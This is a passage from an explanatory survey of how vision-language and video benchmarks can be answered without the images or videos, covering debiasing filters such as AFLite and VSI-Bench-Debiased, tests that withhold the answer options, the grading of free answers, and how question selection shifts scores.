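On MMStar, by contrast, training revealed guessable questions that tests of untrained models had mostly missed. Models did equally well without the image on 20.2% of the benchmark's questions, but *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* attributes 17.0 of those 20.2 percentage points to coincidence.

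The gain can also be too high, because training teaches a model the expected answer format as well as the patterns. The first version of the paper reported gains of 31.4 points on VSI-Bench, 33.3 on CV-Bench and 8.6 on MMMU. Learning the format may explain some of the difference between the versions. The conclusion about MMMU changed completely, so small gains are weak evidence.

### What a model can learn about dishwashers

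A trained language model doesn't show which patterns it uses, so Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on features they chose by hand. The random forest runs in seconds and shows which features matter most. However, one feature for CV-Bench used the correct answer to the question being predicted, and the revised paper excludes it from the results.

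On VSI-Bench's object-size questions, the forest scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most frequent answer. It relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object in the training questions. In *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 68.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3% on the same task with the videos. The forest had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own answers, but its score shows that a model needs little visual information to do well on this task.

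Some objects' sizes are much easier to guess than others. Dishwashers average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, while ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm. Suppose a model always answers with the average, and the object in the video is one standard deviation larger. The error is under 4% for the dishwasher, which earns full credit, and about 44% for the ceiling light, which earns 0.2.

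A model can legitimately use the usual size of a dishwasher, as people do when they judge distances in a room. But a question that can be answered from this knowledge alone can't show whether a model can measure anything in a video. Benchmark designers can drop objects with standard sizes or choose examples whose sizes vary more.

### Removing questions in rounds

Brown and colleagues also use the bias scores to choose which questions to remove, in a procedure they call iterative bias pruning. It removes a small batch of the questions with the highest scores, trains again on the rest, recalculates every score and repeats until it has removed a set number of questions or no score exceeds a chosen threshold. Recalculating matters because each removal changes the patterns. Once the procedure has removed most of the questions in which books are closer, "choose the books" stops working, and the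 remaining questions about books can stay.

This approach comes from AFLite, a filter that Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues introduced in *WinoGrande* (2019). WinoGrande is a text benchmark in which a model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two names or objects. The researchers used a neural network to turn each of about 47,000 questions into a list of numbers. They then trained 64 simple classifiers, each on 10,000 randomly chosen questions, and had each one predict the answers to the rest. A question's score was the share of these predictions that were correct:

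predictability = correct predictions / all predictions for that question

In each round, they removed up to 500 of the most predictable questions, taking only those that scored at least 0.75. They stopped when fewer than 500 qualified, which left 12,282 questions. Many of the removed questions paired a positive word with a positive outcome. In one, a monkey loved the balls and ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting, so a model can answer by matching "exciting" with "loved".

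Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested AFLite on SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The language model RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the original data and 62.6% after filtering. Training on an equally small random sample lowered its score only to 88.3%, so the smaller training set was not the main cause. When the researchers used a single model to remove the same number of examples in one pass, RoBERTa scored 72.1%, so the repeated rounds also mattered.

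Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may discard questions that are simply easy. It also broke up many of WinoGrande's question pairs, which crowd workers had written as nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. Sakaguchi and colleagues say about a third of the remaining questions lack their partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) says slightly more than half do. By then a newer model had reached 91.2% on WinoGrande, so the filter had not kept the benchmark hard for long.

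AFLite trains its classifiers on the same collection it filters. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) instead trains them only on a benchmark's training questions and applies them to the test questions. This second approach isn't possible for the many recent benchmarks that have no training set.

### What filtering did to VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues created VSI-Bench-Debiased, the version they released, by hand-writing separate filters for each type of question. The filters removed 2,768 questions (54%) and left 2,362.

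To test the debiased benchmark, they used LLaVA-Video-7B, a vision-language model they had trained on 10,000 similar questions. Without the video, its score fell from 44.7% on the original benchmark to 32.0% on the debiased one. With the video, it fell from 57.1% to 48.7%. The gap between its scores with and without the video therefore grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points.

A smaller benchmark could produce a different gap by chance, so the researchers also removed questions at random. The table compares random removal with the hand-written filters and automated pruning based on the random forest.

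| Method | Questions left | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 5,130 | 12.4 |
| Random removal | 2,362 | 12.4 |
| Automated, ranking numerical and multiple-choice questions separately | 4,130 | 12.4 |
| Automated, removing the same share of every type | 2,360 | 14.1 |
| Automated, removing as many of each type as the hand-written filters | 2,362 | 14.5–14.7 |
| Hand-written filters | 2,362 | 16.7 |

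Removing questions at random left the gap unchanged, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points over ten attempts, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Automated pruning produced at most about half of the increase, and none of it when it removed only a fifth of the questions.

Filters aimed at known patterns also did better in *Judging by the Cover* (2026), which cleaned the text benchmark TruthfulQA. After AFLite, a classifier that used only surface cues still scored 0.603 at separating true answers from false ones, where 0.5 is chance. After a cleanup aimed at six cues, it scored 0.528. This comparison is biased towards the targeted method, because the classifier uses the same cues that the cleanup removed.

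The hand-written filters made the test cleaner, but even they discarded many questions on which the video helped. Because the scores are averages over questions, we can calculate the scores on the removed ones. With the video, the fine-tuned model scored about 64% on these questions, compared with about 56% without it.

Which questions are removed also depends heavily on the diagnostic tool. When the language model selected 200 questions to remove and the random forest selected 1,000, only 68 were on both lists. Two unrelated lists of those lengths would share about 39. Replacing Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B changed about 40% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions. Brown and colleagues accept that there is no single correct pruned set.

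### A different mix of questions

The filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction, but only 2% of the easy ones. As a result, the easy ones rose from 4% to 9% of the benchmark, while the medium ones fell from 7% to 2%. The filters also removed 63% of the object-size questions and 31% of the room-size questions.

The change in the mix of question types doesn't seem to explain the wider gap. When the researchers removed questions at random but took as many of each type as the hand-written filters had, the gap was still 12.4 points. The change in mix does make a fall in a model's overall score harder to interpret. Averaging over the eight tasks, as *ReTAC* does, keeps large tasks from counting more than small ones, but the questions within each task have still changed.

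### Which models the filters affected

The next table gives percentage scores with and without the video, and the change in the gap between them.

| Model | Original, with / without | Debiased, with / without | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S | 66.1 / 46.9 | 58.3 / 32.3 | +6.8 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned | 57.1 / 44.7 | 48.7 / 32.0 | +4.3 |
| InternVL3-9B | 43.6 / 32.5 | 41.5 / 28.2 | +2.2 |
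| InternVL2.5-8B | 44.0 / 31.6 | 37.5 / 24.2 | +0.9 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 45.3 / 32.5 | 38.4 / 25.1 | +0.5 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 37.0 / 25.9 | 31.9 / 20.2 | +0.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 35.9 / 27.0 | 29.6 / 21.2 | −0.5 |

The gap between scores with and without the video widened most for the two models with the highest blind scores. One had trained on questions like those in VSI-Bench, and the other, Cambrian-S, on a large collection of spatial data. The remaining models had learned fewer of the patterns, so removing those patterns had little effect on the gap. For most of these models, both scores fell by similar amounts, probably because the questions left are harder.

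Developers now use the debiased set as evidence that training has taught a model to understand space. *SIMS-V* (2025) trained LLaVA-Video-7B on simulated scenes and concludes from a gain of 7.7 points on the debiased set that the model learned "genuine visual reasoning". But Brown and colleagues' fine-tuning shows that such a gain can come largely from the text. It raised LLaVA-Video's score on the debiased set by 17.4 points with the video and by 11.7 points without it. On the original benchmark, the score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 without it. Simulated scenes may teach fewer of VSI-Bench's patterns, but only testing the trained model without the video would show that.

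A small drop between the two versions isn't strong evidence of spatial understanding either. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) argues that its models understand space because they lost only 6.3 points, with the larger one falling from 63.3% to 57.0%. LLaVA-OneVision-7B also lost 6.3 points, and it scored far lower on both versions.

Like B-Clean, these filters can make errors in the answer key more common. If 5% of the original answers were wrong and the filters removed none of them, wrong answers would make up 11% of the debiased set. *ReVSI* (2026) points out that answers calculated from 3D scans often don't match what the video shows, and some VSI-Bench questions are about objects the model can't see. It therefore rebuilds the benchmark instead of filtering it.

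Another option is to keep every question but weight them differently. *Hidden Sensitivity in Spatial Reasoning Evaluation* found that the size of the correct answer and the type of object strongly affect scores on VSI-Bench. When it reweights the questions to balance these factors, the ranking of models changes substantially.

### Questions that need only one of several images

The Test-set Stress-Test uses only text, so it can't detect questions that are meant to require several images but can be answered from one. *ASTERISM* (November 2026) searched for these in 19 benchmarks with 32,688 questions. In one question, a model has to name the place shown in two photographs. One shows the Marina Bay Sands hotel and the other shows the Merlion statue, and either is enough to answer "Singapore".

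The search began with an automatic filter that used four open vision-language models from different developers. Each model received one image at a time and answered the question once for each rotation of the options. The filter removed a question if all four models answered correctly for every rotation with the same image and a statistical test ruled out luck. With two options, four models guessing at random would need eight correct answers to pass for a given image, a chance of one in 256. This strict rule removed only 545 questions in the first stage.

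Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then separately answered each remaining question, first from the text alone and then with all the images, and named any single image that was sufficient. They agreed on whether to keep the question in 92.2% of cases, and a person decided the rest. After correcting faulty answers and formats, the researchers ran the filter a final time, which removed another 1,015 of the original questions.

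One image was enough to answer 21.2% of the questions, and the text alone was enough for another 3.0%. The combined share was only 2.4% for MMSI-Bench, which tests spatial relations between views, but 55.8% for MaRVL, which asks whether a statement about two photographs is true. A single photograph can often disprove such a statement.

Models made most of these verdicts. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 1,000 questions and agreed with the audit on 82.6% of their answers, about as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the verdicts are about as reliable as one person's, but also that whether one image is enough is often debatable.

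Tests on 23 other models support the overall result. The researchers replaced all but one image with plain grey and calculated how much of the benefit of the images remained:

recovery ratio = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with none)

The median was 0.78 on questions the audit removed and 0.18 on those it kept. The kept questions therefore require more than one image much more often, though a model can still do somewhat better with one image than with none.

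Models also seem to rely on single images when they shouldn't. On the kept questions, 75–85% of the wrong answers from three models matched an answer the same model had given when shown only one image. Picking a wrong option at random would produce a match 46–53% of the time. Some of the excess may come from distractors that a model tends to pick whichever images it sees, but an excess remained when the researchers excluded wrong answers that the model had also given without any images.

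ASTERISM-Lite is a subset of 400 difficult questions for the strongest models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.9% on it, GPT-6 Astra 62.8% and the best open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 60.7%. The researchers chose these questions because open models had done worst on them, which may put open models at a disadvantage.

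## Video benchmarks with the answer options withheld

Filtering removes questions that a model can guess, but each remaining question still comes with options that include the correct answer. Removing the options is a more radical change. It blocks every shortcut that depends on them and prevents most lucky guesses. Researchers have done this with several video benchmarks, so we can compare scores on the same questions with and without options.

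### How VideoEval-Pro removes the options

Ma, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *VideoEval-Pro*, started with 5,562 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks of long videos. They kept the correct option as the reference answer and threw away the distractors. Some questions make no sense without their options, and others are too easy or hard to grade, so the researchers applied four filters:

1. Drop questions about videos shorter than ten minutes.
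2. Drop questions whose options average more than five words, because long answers are harder to grade.
3. Show Gemini 2.0 Flash the question without its options, and drop it if the model says that answering requires comparing options, a given timestamp or the subtitles.
4. Show Gemini 2.0 Flash one random frame of the video, and drop the question if the model answers it correctly both with and without options.

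This left 1,289 questions about 465 videos, which average 38 minutes. The reference answers average two words. GPT-4o grades each free-form answer and gives credit only if the answer includes all the essential information in the reference and contradicts none of it.

All 21 models scored lower without options, by 15.8 to 26.0 points. The table shows five of them, plus Gemini 2.5 Pro from the longer results table on TIGER-Lab's *VideoEval-Pro* page. The last column is the free-answer score we would expect if a model lost only its lucky guesses, assuming a chance level of 25% because most questions have four options. All figures are percentages.

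| Model | With options | Free answers | Free answers, if only guessing were lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 44.2 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.0 | 40.8 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 59.5 | 34.2 | 46.0 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 53.2 | 27.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.9 | 27.7 | 29.2 |
| Video-LLaVA | 27.7 | 11.0 | 3.6 |

Lucky guesses explain nearly the whole drop for Qwen2.5-VL and about half of it for GPT-4.1. Video-LLaVA did better than predicted, so its multiple-choice score probably understated its ability. The researchers graded the multiple-choice answers by exact text matching, which gives no credit for a right answer in the wrong format.

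The rest of the drop does not necessarily come from shortcuts. In one example, the question is what kind of vehicle a man is riding. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose "ox cart" from a list that also included a horse carriage, but without the list it answered "That's a horse". It may have guessed "ox cart", or the list may have made it check whether the animal was an ox.

The fourth filter probably widens the gap too, because it removes questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash gets right in both formats but keeps those it gets right only with options.

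Ma and colleagues also report that models given a single frame score only about 10% on VideoEval-Pro, compared with about 45% on Video-MME, one of the source benchmarks. This comparison is unfair because guessing earns about 25% on Video-MME, and the filter had already removed questions answerable from one frame. The scores with more frames are more informative. They kept rising up to 512 frames on VideoEval-Pro, but levelled off or fell after 256 on Video-MME.

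The researchers argue that multiple-choice scores are also unreliable for ranking models. InternVL3 beat Qwen2.5-VL by 1.5 points with answer options and lost by 3.0 points without them. But the 1.5-point lead is within sampling error, and the study's six commercial models ranked in the top six in both formats.

Removing the options sometimes turns a question into a much bigger task. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) tests whether models can keep track of a character's outfits through a long video. In the free-answer version, models must describe every outfit in order, whereas the original only requires choosing an option. InternVL2-8B fell from 38.0% to 13.0%, even with half credit for partly correct answers, and none of the 151 free answers from three small models was fully correct. Those models can't describe the outfits reliably, but the drop doesn't show how they chose among the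 options in the original version.

### Six benchmarks without the video

Piercy and colleagues, who found that shuffling the options barely changed any scores, also tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on six multiple-choice benchmarks with and without the video. They then applied five simple rules that use no model, such as choosing the longest option, the one that shares the most words with the question or the one least like the others. The table shows the best rule for each benchmark. Scores are percentages.

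| Benchmark | Chance level | Best simple rule | Blind | With video | Blind retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 29.7 | 47.6 | 80.6 | 0.46 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 74.7 | 0.32 |
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 23.0 | 40.3 | 86.7 | 0.30 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 29.2 | 40.4 | 84.1 | 0.26 |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 68.2 | 0.25 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 35.7 | 37.8 | 82.6 | 0.12 |

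Gemini kept an average of 29% of its margin over chance without the video. The best of the five simple rules did slightly better than guessing, but this exaggerates the rules' usefulness because the researchers picked it after seeing the results.

EgoSchema, which uses first-person videos, has the most serious problem. One question asks how the person works with "the clay and clay mould", and only the correct option mentions a mould. Another asks for two materials used to stir paint, and only the correct option names two. The style of the options is also a clue, because in both questions three of the four distractors use flowery wording such as "Carefully, c employs his skillful hands", while the correct answer is plain.

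Other questions test general knowledge. One LVBench question asks which floor Shibuya Sky, an observation deck in Tokyo, is on.

The study also has a "no question" test, which hides both the question and the options, so Gemini saw only the video and an instruction to reply with a letter. It scored about as well as random guessing. Piercy and colleagues write that removing the question eliminates most of the blind advantage, but the result shows only that Gemini gained nothing from favouring certain letters. Gemini might still be able to choose answers by matching the options to the video, as small models did when they scored 57.3% on NExT-QA's original distractors without the question.

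Multiple-choice video questions can be written to be harder to answer without the video. *MINERVA* (2025) reports that models given only its questions and options scored close to chance, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.2% with the video.

### Video-MME v2's group score

*Video-MME-v2* (2026) has 800 videos with four linked questions each, and nearly all the questions have eight options. Its makers tested draft questions on models such as Gemini 3 Pro to find weak distractors and questions that could be answered from the text alone. Gemini 3.6 Flash still scored twice the chance level without the video.

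The benchmark's official score depends on how many questions in a group a model answers correctly. Some groups test one ability in several ways, and for these the score is

group score = (correct answers / 4)²

A model that gets two of the four questions right therefore scores 0.25 instead of 0.5. In other groups, the questions follow the steps of an argument, and only correct answers before the first mistake count. If a model gets the first, second and fourth questions right, the fourth answer gets no credit.

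Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 68.2% of the individual questions correctly and had a group score of 51.5%. The makers of Video-MME v2 interpret such gaps as a lack of consistency, but squaring lowers the score even if a model's errors are unrelated. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, its expected score on the first kind of group is

p² + p(1 − p)/4

With p = 0.682, this is 51.9%, almost exactly Gemini's result. The expected score on the second kind of group is lower, so the group score is not evidence that Gemini was unusually inconsistent.

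The same formula gives a smaller gap between models and people. Gemini 3 Pro had a group score of 49.4, and human experts had 90.7. If errors on the first kind of group were unrelated, those scores would correspond to answering about 66% and 95% of individual questions correctly, a gap of 28 points instead of 41.

### Matching free answers to the options

Piercy and colleagues also asked the questions from all six benchmarks without giving the answer options. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, separately compared each free answer with the text of the correct option and rated it from 0 to 100. A rating of at least 80 counted as correct.

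A low rating may only mean that Gemini worded the answer differently. To check this, the researchers had another model match each free answer to the closest option, or to "none" if nothing fitted. Gemini never saw the options. If wording were the only problem, this matching would bring the score back to its multiple-choice level.

| Benchmark | With options (%) | Free answers, Claude as judge (%) | Free answers, GPT as judge (%) | Free answers matched to options (%) |
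|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7 | 63.2 | 54.0 | 77.1 |
| EgoSchema | 80.6 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 73.9 |
| LVBench | 84.1 | 63.8 | 56.0 | 67.7 |
| QBench-Video | 74.7 | 64.2 | 60.3 | 66.2 |
| Perception Test | 82.6 | 65.6 | 64.5 | 69.8 |
| Video-MME v2 | 68.2 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 49.3 |

On EgoSchema, Gemini's score fell by 58 points when Claude graded its free answers, and matching each answer to the closest option recovered 51 of those points. The correct options there are long descriptions, so a free answer can easily leave out a detail and still be closer to the correct option than to any other. On the other five benchmarks, matching recovered an average of only 6 of the 19 lost points.

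Losing the chance to guess explains little of the remaining drop in accuracy. On LVBench, the matching model returned "none" for 12.6% of the free-form answers, and guessing on those would add about 3 points. Gemini was still 16 points below its score with options, so seeing the options must have helped it in some other way.

### Showing the options only at the end

The options could help a model look for the right evidence or only help it choose an answer. Piercy and colleagues separated these two effects using agents, which search a video in several steps. For example, an agent might look for a scene, inspect some frames and then decide where to look next. An agent that knows the options are lemon, mug, knife and phone can search for each one.

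The researchers tested three agents. Deep Video Discovery searches captions of the video and uses OpenAI's o3, while Active Video Perception works without captions and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro. The third, Gaia, is a proprietary system whose workings they don't disclose.

Their method, Option-Delayed Replay, works as follows:

1. The agent tries to answer the question without seeing the options, and the researchers save every step of its search.
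2. They restore the agent to a saved point, including its earlier messages and everything its tools found.
3. They show it the options. If they do this halfway, it can continue searching. If they do it at the last step, it has to choose immediately.

When the researchers showed the options only at the last step, every agent scored within 3.4 points of its normal multiple-choice score on every benchmark. In 17 of 18 comparisons, this also produced higher scores than matching the agents' free answers to the options. Scores did not change systematically when the researchers resumed a saved search without showing the options, so resuming the search did not explain the improvement.

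The options seem to help mostly when the agent chooses an answer. They may also help the search a little, since Gaia scored 3.2 points lower on LVBench when it saw the options only at the end (95% interval 1.6 to 4.8 points). When the options appeared halfway, the agents searched for clips more often, but they didn't stop earlier or look at different parts of the video.

Piercy and colleagues describe the searches as "faithful" because the options can't influence them. They acknowledge that the final choice can still depend on shortcuts, since the agent sees all the options when it chooses. To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose Gaia keeps every answer that the matching model marked as correct, and answers the remaining questions as accurately as it does without the video. On LVBench, it would score 67.8 + 0.322 × 38.3 = 80.1%. The table shows the same calculation for all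 six benchmarks, in percent.

| Benchmark | Options throughout | Options at the last step | Free answers, matched | Blind | Matched answers plus blind guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 85.5 | 85.5 | 78.4 | 42.2 | 87.5 |
| EgoSchema | 81.0 | 80.8 | 72.8 | 44.4 | 84.9 |
| LVBench | 82.3 | 79.2 | 67.8 | 38.3 | 80.1 |
| QBench-Video | 68.3 | 65.6 | 60.8 | 42.7 | 77.5 |
| Perception Test | 80.6 | 78.9 | 73.6 | 37.2 | 83.4 |
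| Video-MME v2 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 47.2 | 27.7 | 61.8 |

On five of the six benchmarks, guessing from the text would be enough to explain the improvement at the last step. The calculation probably overestimates the gain from guessing, because questions that Gaia fails in free text are probably also harder to guess. On Video-MME v2, Gaia did almost five points better than the calculation predicts, so the options probably helped it use something it had seen. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could show the options to an agent whose saved search came from a different video.

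### Grading free answers

Without answer options, a score depends on which model grades the answers. Claude's average rating was up to 14.7 points higher than GPT-5.4 mini's for the same set of answers. After the researchers converted the ratings to right or wrong, the two models' scores still differed by up to 11.9 points.

The rating an answer needs to count as correct affects the size of the drop even more. Averaged over all the systems, benchmarks and judges, multiple-choice scores were 13.0 points higher than free-answer scores with a threshold of 50, 29.1 points higher with a threshold of 80, and 42.2 points higher with a threshold of 90. The researchers chose 80 in advance because their grading instructions describe it as "mostly correct".

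Wrong answer keys affect both formats. Piercy and colleagues had 34 outside annotators go through all 1,549 LVBench questions. Each annotator wrote a free answer and noted the part of the video that supported it, then saw the official key and picked a matching option if there was one. They excluded 19 questions as unanswerable and changed the answer key for 313 of the remaining 1,530 (20.5%).

The annotators chose a different original option for 94 questions, or 6.1% of the total. For the other 219 changed answers, they chose an option whose text they had rewritten, which could mean anything from a clearer wording to a completely different answer. The changes therefore don't show that a fifth of the published keys pointed to the wrong option. Gemini scored 84.1% with those keys, which would be surprising if a fifth of them were badly wrong. With the corrected keys, it scored 84.9%, and Gaia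 rose from 82.2% to 86.3%.

Some questions had simpler faults. One question about the words on the screen lists "RACE TO RESCUE" as two of its options, only one of which is counted as correct. Removing the options would fix this question, but not one with a wrong reference answer. VideoEval-Pro took 714 of its 1,289 questions from LVBench, so it may have inherited many of these errors.

### A benchmark designed for free answers

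Some newer benchmarks never had answer options. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions about 288 images and 234 videos. People infer the answers from the scene, such as whether a car would fit into a gap or why someone stopped running for a bus. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and only 15.1% passed three rounds of review.

An answer earns credit only if it includes every fact on the question's list of required facts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of the 25 models, at 53.6%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 44.6%. Twenty people answered under the same conditions and scored 93.1%.

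Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%. It answered 67 questions correctly at least once in three attempts, but only four correctly all three times. Most of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses. A model can guess some answers because 71.5% of the questions require only one fact, and some have just two possible answers, such as whether a rowing boat passed in front of another boat or behind it. Elorian, one of the companies behind the benchmark, nevertheless says in *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) that a model can't pass by guessing.

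The 6.6% may also be too low. The blind-test prompt included an instruction not to guess if information was missing, and earlier tests suggest that a model scores higher when the prompt is written as if the missing image were present. Even so, the 47-point difference is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra needed the images and videos for most of its correct answers.

The specific lists of facts seem to have made grading more consistent. When Guo and colleagues had three models from different companies grade the same answers, each pair agreed on more than 95% of them. This agreement doesn't show that the reference answers are right, because the graders are given those answers but not the images.

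For one photograph of horses pulling a plough, the reference answer is that the chains are taut. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered "slack" on every attempt. The models may share a weakness, or the reference answer may be wrong. The human score suggests that wrong reference answers are uncommon, since people would usually lose points on them too.

Letting models inspect the images and videos with software tools helped, but didn't close the gap. On 388 of the questions, Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 41.2% to 57.7% with these tools. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score with them, at 59.3%.

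## How much of a score drop comes from lost shortcuts

GPT-4.1 lost 23 points when VideoEval-Pro withheld the answer options, and five small models lost an average of 29 points when GroundAttack rewrote the distractors in NExT-QA. Withholding the options also reduced the score expected from guessing to nearly zero, while rewriting the distractors left it at 20%. After correction for chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect score, the first drop is 0.11 and the second is 0.36.

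The table shows the same comparison for the earlier cases. A corrected drop of 0.10 means the model lost a tenth of the distance between guessing and a perfect score.

| Test and change | Shortcut it blocks | Model | Raw drop (points) | Chance level, before → after (%) | Corrected drop | Human scores, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual7W, new distractors of both kinds | Matching options to the image or the question alone | Trained network | 13.7 | 25.0 → 14.3 | 0.10 | 88.4 → 84.1 |
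| NExT-QA, GroundAttack distractors | Matching options to the video | Average of five | 28.6 | 20 → 20 | 0.36 | No retest |
| MMBench, rotated options | Position preferences | GPT-4v | 10.8 | 25 → 0.4 | 0.06 | No retest |
| MMMU to photographed MMMU-Pro | Answering from the text | GPT-4o | 19.4 | 22.1 → 12.4 | 0.18 | Estimated only |
| MMMU, AutoConverter distractors | Ruling out weak distractors | Average of four | 1.1 | 25 → 25 | 0.01 | No retest |
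| CineMME, two rounds of rewriting | Whatever led a model to the key | Qwen3-VL-30B | 46.4 | 16.7 → 16.7 | 0.56 | New version only |
| NaturalBench, groups of four | Ignoring the image or the question | GPT-4o | 42.0 | 50 → 6.25 | 0.28 | 97.5 → 92.1 |
| MMEvalPro, triplets | Reaching the key without the steps behind it | GPT-4o | 34.6 | 31.3 → 2.5 | 0.20 | 72.7 → 62.9 |
| NEJM questions, swapped images | Repeating a learned answer | GPT-5 | 31.6 | 20 → 20 | 0.40 | No retest |
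| VSI-Bench, filtered questions | Learned answer patterns | Fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B | 8.4 | Partial credit | – | No retest |
| VideoEval-Pro, no options | Anything that uses the options | GPT-4.1 | 23.2 | 25 → 0 | 0.11 | No retest |

The three largest corrected drops come from CineMME, the swapped medical images and GroundAttack. None of these studies had people answer both versions, so faulty questions could account for part of the drop without anyone noticing.

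On MMEvalPro, people's raw score fell by almost ten points, but their corrected score rose slightly, from 0.60 to 0.62. GPT-4o's corrected score fell from 0.49 to 0.28. The triplets removed only the points people had gained from lucky guesses, partly because people found the added questions easier than the originals.

The correction doesn't remove the penalty that group scores impose on ordinary slips, which explains most of GPT-4o's drop on NaturalBench.

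### How choosing the questions lowers a score

Some designers remove or rewrite the questions that a chosen model answers correctly, which can cause a large drop in its score even if the questions contain no shortcuts. Suppose a model guesses on 1,000 four-option questions and gets about 250 right. If the designers remove those 250, the model's original answers score 0% on the remaining 750. If it guesses again on those 750, it gets about 188 right, or 25%.

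Repeating the test before removing anything reduces this problem. The rule that Yue and colleagues used for MMMU-Pro required at least six correct answers in ten attempts. For a model that guesses independently each time, the probability of passing is

P(6 or more correct) = Σ C(10, i) × 0.25^i × 0.75^(10 − i), for i = 6 to 10, ≈ 0.02

where C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose which i attempts succeed. The rule would therefore remove about 20 of the 1,000 questions instead of 250. MMMU-Pro also required at least three of its four models to pass. If all four guessed independently, this would happen on about 3 questions in 100,000, or less than one question in the whole of MMMU.

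But a model's guesses on the same question are not independent, because it often picks the same option each time. Suppose it picks one option 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time, and that its most frequent pick is correct on a quarter of the questions, as expected by chance. The model passes the six-out-of-ten test 85% of the time when that pick is correct, and almost never otherwise. The rule then removes about 212 questions, nearly as many as a single run would.

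On a rerun, this model would score only about 13% on the remaining questions, because the option it tends to pick is now nearly always wrong. Another model whose usual picks are unrelated to this one's would still score 25%. Question selection can therefore push a score below chance even when every question is valid, which may have happened to GLM-4.1V on CineMME.

Different models also tend to make the same guesses. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* found that when two of its three models were wrong on the same MMStar question, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the answers across questions, the figure was 26–27%. Adding models to a filter therefore prevents fewer removals due to lucky guesses than the calculation for independent guesses suggests. Shared guesses also mean that filtering can lower the scores of models that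 weren't used in the filter.

### Harder questions without any lost shortcuts

A change can also make a test harder for a model that uses no shortcuts, as the extra options and photographed questions in MMMU-Pro probably did. In one of Yue and colleagues' photographed examples, the model chose the League of Nations because it focused on a picture from the First World War, although the wider context pointed to the Second World War and the United Nations. This mistake doesn't suggest that the model used a shortcut on the typed version.

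Removing easy questions has a similar effect. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, reduced 23,250 questions from 18 image benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, to 7,262 in three steps:

1. They removed 9,465 questions that five models answered too often from the text alone.
2. They removed 4,954 more on which 12 vision-language models averaged above 90% with the images.
3. They removed 1,569 that human experts confirmed as faulty.

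The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points. The paper concludes that the removed questions had inflated the scores, but removing easy questions lowers the average even if answering them requires the image. For example, if models averaged 95% on the questions removed in the second step and 45% on those that remained, that step alone would lower the average from 63% to 45%.

A hard question may need its image even if models do no worse without it. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang and colleagues discuss a question about which numbered points on a graph of a nerve signal show the resting potential. Answering it requires the graph, but a model that reads charts badly may fail with or without it. The audit's three models did as well without the image as with it on 303 MMStar questions. All three failed 164 of these both with and without the image, and all three answered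 only 26 correctly without it.

### Are adversarial tests fair?

Researchers working on text benchmarks had already debated whether a test can become harder without becoming fairer. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Jason Phang and colleagues filtered four text benchmarks with AFLite, using each of 18 language models in turn as the filter, and tested all 18 on the questions each filter left. On MNLI, where chance is about 33%, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, but none exceeded 45% after the strongest model had filtered it.

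The choice of filter model also affected the ranking. When a model took a test it had filtered, it usually fell several places and never rose. The order of the other models changed from filter to filter. Stronger filters also left more questions whose answers human annotators had disagreed on.

The researchers found some signs of the same bias in questions that people wrote to fool a particular model. In the later rounds of ANLI, a dataset of such questions, the target model RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance, while most other models scored close to chance.

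In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to adversarial filtering itself. Filtering removes the questions that test skills the filter model already has, so the benchmark no longer checks whether other models have those skills. A new model can then rank first by making different mistakes from the filter model rather than fewer.

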